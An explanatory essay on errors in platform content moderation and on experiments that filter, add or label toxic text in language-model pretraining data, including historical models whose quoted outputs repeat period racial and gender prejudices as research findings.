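Even at the lower error rates, the number of mistakes is large. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Together, that is about 570,000 a day, but less than one in a thousand of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in those three months.

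### Mostly spam and fake accounts

Like web filters, platforms mostly remove junk. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts and 157 million pieces of spam from Facebook, according to *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (Meta, 2026). It found more than 99% of both before anyone reported them. The fake-account total excludes attempts that Meta blocked at registration, and Meta catches many of the rest within minutes of their creation, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Few of the removed accounts, therefore, had time to post an argument. Some fake accounts last longer, and Meta (2026) estimates that about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter were fake.

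Hate speech accounts for far fewer removals. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Both the Declaration and the wampum belt fell under the hate speech rules, so the error rate for those rules matters most here. An average that includes spam provides very little information about that rate.

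Suppose a platform removes 200 million pieces of spam, 93% of them correctly, and 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, only half of them correctly. Its overall precision is 92.3%. If it made no mistakes about hateful conduct, its precision would rise only to 93.1%. That difference of less than one percentage point represents 1.7 million wrongly removed posts in which people quote slurs, condemn groups or describe atrocities.

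In *False Positive Volume* (2025), Meta says it measures precision for spam and for incitement separately before adding up the mistakes, but its headline percentages are for each platform as a whole. The Oversight Board had warned in 2021 that a system that does well on average could do "quite poorly on subcategories of content". At that time Meta couldn't say how often it removed posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it, because its reviewers recorded only whether a post broke the rules, not whether an exception applied. Anyone who wanted a sample of such posts would have had to assemble it by hand. The rate at which platforms remove dissenting posts is unknown for the same reason that it is unknown for filters.

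Moderation mistakes do not seem to be evenly spread. In January 2025, Meta admitted that automated flagging had caused many errors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the admission but pointed to a report from the same week that some of those errors had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025). The C4 word list had a similar effect on web pages, so writing on LGBTQ+ subjects may have been at risk of removal both on the platform and in the data pipeline.

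### Automated reviewers in 2026

In March 2026 Meta began introducing more advanced AI systems to enforce its content rules. Employees told the Guardian in November that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that they also said the new systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its tests the newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more real violations. Both accounts could be right, since a system can improve on average while doing worse in Turkish or Portuguese.

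The employees also complained that users now find it much harder to reach a person who can reverse a decision. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These counts include only cases the group heard about, and Infobae notes that they don't show that every decision was wrong or that AI made it. Across all platforms, the group knew of 296 cases in which someone had appealed, and it could document a reply in only 98.

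Account bans are a particular concern because they can remove everything a person has posted. In June 2026 Meta's Oversight Board raised "due process concerns" about them (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). It asked Meta for clearer explanations and human review of difficult appeals.

Meta's rules are also still changing. In March 2026 it announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose network of militant anti-fascists, when a post also contains signs of a threat. The rule is narrower than a ban on either subject, but it makes the threshold for removing a threatening phrase depend partly on the cause the post discusses.

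### Banned communities in GPT-2's data

Moderation also lets through a good deal of material, including pages in OpenWebText that users had shared in banned or quarantined subreddits. Quarantine hides a community from casual visitors, but software can still copy its posts. A banned community disappears from the site, although outside archives may keep a record of it. *RealToxicityPrompts* identified at least 63,000 such documents in WebText, the data OpenAI used to train GPT-2. At least 40,000 of them had been shared in The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The true numbers are probably higher, because OpenAI hadn't published the pages' addresses, so the researchers could trace only documents that also appeared in OpenWebText.

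Reddit's action didn't keep this material out, for two reasons. The documents were pages on other websites, so Reddit could remove a link or a whole discussion but not the page itself. Reddit also acted too late in the largest case, quarantining The_Donald in June 2019, four months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The finding is therefore good evidence that moderation doesn't remove material from collections that already exist, but weaker evidence about what happens when a platform deletes posts early.

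Not all of this material was simple abuse. One of the toxic documents the researchers print had been shared in The_Donald and scored 0.84 on the toxicity classifier Perspective. Its writer complains that liberals who call criticism of Hillary Clinton sexist are happy to insult Melania Trump, and seems to repeat the insults to condemn them. The wampum belt post had the same structure but very different politics.

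### Who gets a post back

Defenders of moderation can point out that both famous removals were errors under Facebook's own rules, and that Facebook reversed them. A short absence also matters little for training data, because a post that is missing for a day, or even three weeks, can still be in next month's crawl if the site allows crawlers.

But the two posts came back by routes most people can't use. The *Vindicator* could publish its complaint, and it waited a day. The artist, who had no newspaper, lost twice before human reviewers and waited three weeks for a Board that hears only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives. The Los Angeles Times article on the Declaration mentions, in half a sentence, that moderators had also deleted posts by activists and journalists in Myanmar, Kashmir and the Palestinian territories, who were much closer to being dissenters than a Texas newspaper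 quoting Thomas Jefferson.

A successful appeal can leave a writer better represented in training data than if nobody had removed the post. The Oversight Board's decision describes the belt, explains its title and quotes the artist, on an open website that a crawler can read more easily than Facebook. Suppose the former prisoner had posted his account of solitary confinement on Facebook, including the guards' insults, and a reviewer had removed it as abuse. If he had appealed once, heard nothing and given up, a crawler would find neither the post nor an article about its removal.

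## Models trained with and without the filtered text

A filter that removes dissenting writing harms a model only if the model then lacks something it would otherwise have learned. Researchers can test this directly by training otherwise identical models on differently filtered text and comparing them. Pretraining is expensive, so the published comparisons use models far smaller than commercial ones.

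### Stricter and looser filters on the same text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). The text came from the Pile and from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They filtered for toxicity with Google's classifier Perspective, at five thresholds. They filtered for quality with a classifier that Google had used for its own models, which took Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as examples of good text. They also tried inverse filters, which drop the least toxic or the highest-quality text. They then gave every model the same further training on each test's practice questions, so any systematic difference in the results came from pretraining.

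The table gives the change in the average score on question-answering tests, relative to a model trained on all of the C4 text.

| Filter | Text kept | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, loosest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, middle | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7% |
| Quality, loosest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
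| Inverse quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Removing the most toxic 2% of the text did no measurable harm. Stricter thresholds hurt performance, though Longpre and colleagues point out that some of the loss may come from having less text. But the model trained without the least toxic 8% improved, so the kind of text probably matters too. The documents that Perspective scored as most toxic tended to be long and to get higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, perhaps because books contain a good deal of strong language.

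The toxicity filters made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it. The inverse filter gave the best results on every recognition test. This could affect dissenters indirectly, since platforms use language models for moderation, and a model trained on little abuse may be worse at telling abuse from a complaint about it. Longpre and colleagues didn't test that distinction.

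Quality filters raised the average score even when they removed more than half the text, which supports the case for filtering. Scores fell only on questions about books, by 2.2% to 6.7%, even though the classifier's examples of good text included books.

Longpre and colleagues also trained four models on crawls ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then trained each one further on dated news, tweets and scientific papers. A one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points, even when the further training used text from the same year as the test. A one-year gap between the further training and the test lowered them by about 2.8 points. The date of the further training therefore mattered much more, but further training couldn't fully make up for outdated pretraining text. The tests were tasks such as classifying and summarising news, so they don't show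 whether moral views go out of date in the same way.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five points. The trained models' writing became more toxic as the 4chan share rose to 20%, but the toxicity also became easier to suppress. Suppression worked best at a 10% share.

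Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model stores concepts. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction among them. If the training text contains few examples of a concept, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing one disturbs the others. They found that simple classifiers detected toxicity in the activations more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan.

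They then used steering, which shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, along with the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Training text and steering | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
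| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

A fair comparison is between models with similar prediction errors, such as the C4 model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering. Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the Toxigen prompts but slightly more toxic on the others. Results also varied with the method. With DPO, a common way of training a model to prefer some answers to others, adding 10% 4chan text cut toxicity on Toxigen from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary training on example answers, toxicity fell only from 39.3 to 37.6.

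The model Li and colleagues tested is too small, and its training data of some 20 billion tokens too limited, to support their claim of a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text. The experiment weakens the safety argument for strict toxicity filters, because a developer may be able to keep harsh text and control the model's behaviour later. But it doesn't show that dissent would survive that later step, since steering a model away from toxicity might also make it less likely to write like David Walker.

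### Models that stop in 1840, 1913 or 1930

Neither experiment measured a model's moral views or its ability to argue an unpopular moral case. MMLU, the general knowledge test that Li and colleagues used, includes questions about moral disputes, but each has a single accepted answer. The closest evidence comes from models trained only on text written before a cut-off year.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) tried the chatbot version for *The Archive is Not a Toy*. When asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered no and added that "Black and white should be kept separate". In another answer, it called woman "inferior to a man intellectually".

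In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested talkie more systematically. They turned 12 opinion-survey questions into unfinished sentences, had talkie complete each one repeatedly, and favoured the position that appeared most often. Talkie completed the sentence about interracial marriage with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It completed those about spanking a misbehaving child and the death penalty for murder with "justifiable".

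Smaller models in other languages behave similarly. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. One model continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia" with the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The prejudice doesn't appear in every output, since a larger version continued a neutral opening about news from Warsaw with a birth notice that had no ethnic subject. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

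Arguments against the views of race and women in talkie's answers were in print well before 1931. Mary Wollstonecraft defended women's intellect in 1792, as did John Stuart Mill in 1869, and from 1910 W. E. B. Du Bois edited a national magazine that campaigned for racial equality. Talkie's developers haven't published a list of their sources, but a collection of that size very probably includes Wollstonecraft and Mill. If it does, including them wasn't enough to make equality the model's default answer.

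This counts against the strongest version of the training premise, that keeping reformers' writing inclines a model towards reform. By default, a model seems to repeat what most of its training text supports. But it might still state the minority's case well when asked, so a weaker version of the premise could still hold. Polay and colleagues didn't report asking talkie for the best argument against segregation, and Yakura and colleagues asked only for verdicts and reasons.

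Talkie's answers are also imperfect evidence because its developers taught it conversation partly from old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, and used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its replies, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Claude is more likely to have softened the period's prejudices than to have added to them, but the manuals may have made Talkie more conventional than the rest of its training text would have.

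None of these answers is about slavery or women's suffrage. The surveys that Yakura and colleagues drew on began in 1936, when American law had already settled both. Ranke-4B, a family of models built by economic historians with training cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, would be a better source. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920, so asking each version the same questions could show how a model's answers change after a cause succeeds. Testing the effect of filtering would also require training two models with the same cut-off, one of them without suffragist writing, and asking both to make the suffragists' case.

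Even an unfiltered historical collection is missing much of the period's dissent. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of the 54 billion tokens used to train TypewriterLM. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of them. Parliamentary debates supply 193 million tokens, while the separate pamphlet collection, on the American Revolution, supplies 80,000, about as much as a short novel. A reform that reached Parliament is therefore much better represented than one that got no further than pamphlets, although some of Harvard's volumes may contain pamphlets too.

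Polay and colleagues make a similar complaint about talkie, noting that much of the past was never printed, much of what was printed has not been digitised, and few handwritten sources exist as searchable text. According to the newsletter Res Obscura, the effect shows in the characters talkie invents, who tend to be physicians, journalists and gentlemen (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*).

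Later moral history can also leak into training data. TypewriterLM contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a library had catalogued a long-running series under the year it began, and the developers' date filter relied on that year. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could have entered the same way and would be harder to detect than a dated event.

### How many copies an argument needs

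Defenders of filtering can reply that a model doesn't need Walker's *Appeal* to learn Walker's argument. Histories, encyclopedias, museum pages and school lessons explain why abolitionists opposed slavery. Many of these would pass a quality classifier, and even the C4 word list would keep those that don't quote period language.

Longpre and colleagues found evidence that other sources can make up for removed text in this way. They removed one source at a time from the Pile and retrained the model. Scores on academic questions rose by 2.2% without the academic papers and fell by 5.9% without Common Crawl. They suggest that web pages and books cover so many topics that most of the academic information remained after the papers were removed. Abolition is similar, since thousands of ordinary pages explain it.

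In the same experiment, removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, more than removing any other source did. The other sources apparently had no good substitute for much of that material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes deliberately filtering a narrow hazardous subject, knowledge relevant to biological weapons, out of the pretraining text. The resulting models lacked that knowledge but lost little else, and further training didn't easily restore it. A toxicity or quality filter is aimed at style rather than subject, so it would leave the calm, well-edited accounts of abolition in place. But if a view appears only in angry posts and amateur essays, such a filter could have almost the same effect as one aimed at the view.

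Present-day dissent is more likely to be in that position. Abolition has its histories because it won, so the hindsight objection applies here too. A view that almost nobody accepts yet may exist only in a few dozen posts, with no encyclopedia article and no sympathetic historian. Reprinting the posts wouldn't help much, since developers remove near-copies before training, so what matters is how many documents make the case in different words.

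How many of those a model needs is uncertain, but rarity clearly does harm. Li and colleagues ran a toy experiment in which a tiny model had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions, so some had to share space. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, their directions overlapped heavily with those of other patterns, but the overlap dropped sharply as the group became more common. If moral arguments behave similarly, a model might store a rare one as a variant of something more familiar, such as a general complaint about the government.

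Historical models also fail to retain or retrieve much of what their sources probably contain, so a fact's presence in the training text doesn't guarantee that a model can produce it. Luo and colleagues asked such models about major events from Wikipedia's timelines of each century. The best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some further correct detail for 6.2% of 576 events before its cut-off. Talkie did so for 34.5% of 719. Part of the problem is a lack of skill at answering questions, because talkie scored only 2.9% before its developers trained it to converse.

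A biased filter would most endanger views that few documents express. If a model needs 20 different documents to learn an argument, a filter that drops 20% of the documents making that argument leaves enough only if there were at least 25 to start with. A harsher filter that drops 80% leaves enough only if there were at least 100.

| Documents making the case | Left by the first filter | Left by the harsher filter |
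|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |

The model learns the argument under either filter if there are 1,000 documents or more, and under neither if there are 10. The choice of filter determines whether the model learns a view only when the view has between 25 and 99 documents. In practice there is no sharp cut-off, and the number needed surely varies with the model's size and how often training repeats the text. But the range of views at risk is fairly narrow, and most of them will never deserve wider acceptance.

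A model that learns an argument from secondhand accounts may also learn a different version of it. A textbook might report that Walker thought slaves could justly resist but leave out his reasoning about killing in self-defence. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) offers indirect support. It found no evidence that prompting leading models to write as if they lived in an earlier period produces convincing results. A small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided anachronism but wrote less fluently. The leading models failed more in style than in argument, though, and they had probably trained on many old books as well as histories, so missing text may not be the cause.

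### Labelling text instead of deleting it

Developers could avoid some of these losses by keeping the suspect text and labelling it, as PleIAs did with its content warnings in Common Corpus. Li and colleagues tested two labelling methods that Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues had proposed in 2023. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other puts a plain sentence before the text to mark it as toxic or non-toxic. After training, the developer starts each prompt with the label for non-toxic text, so the model continues with the kind of text that followed that label in training.

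| | Toxigen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, no labels | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Numerical score | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| Plain sentence | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |

Both kinds of label roughly halved toxicity on the Toxigen prompts but made little difference on the others. They also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial strings that the labels add to the training data. Weak steering of the model trained on 4chan did better on all three measures. But without steering, that model is more toxic than one trained on C4 alone, and anyone who downloads an open model can switch the steering off.

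The more serious drawback for dissenting writing is that labelling needs a classifier, which makes the same mistakes whether the developer deletes the text or labels it. The former prisoner's post about solitary confinement would stay in the training data, but the classifier might label it toxic because of the guards' insults in it. A chatbot that starts every answer from the harmless label would then be less likely to draw on the post. This would be easier to undo than deletion, because a developer who noticed the mistake could prompt the model with the toxic label or with no label.
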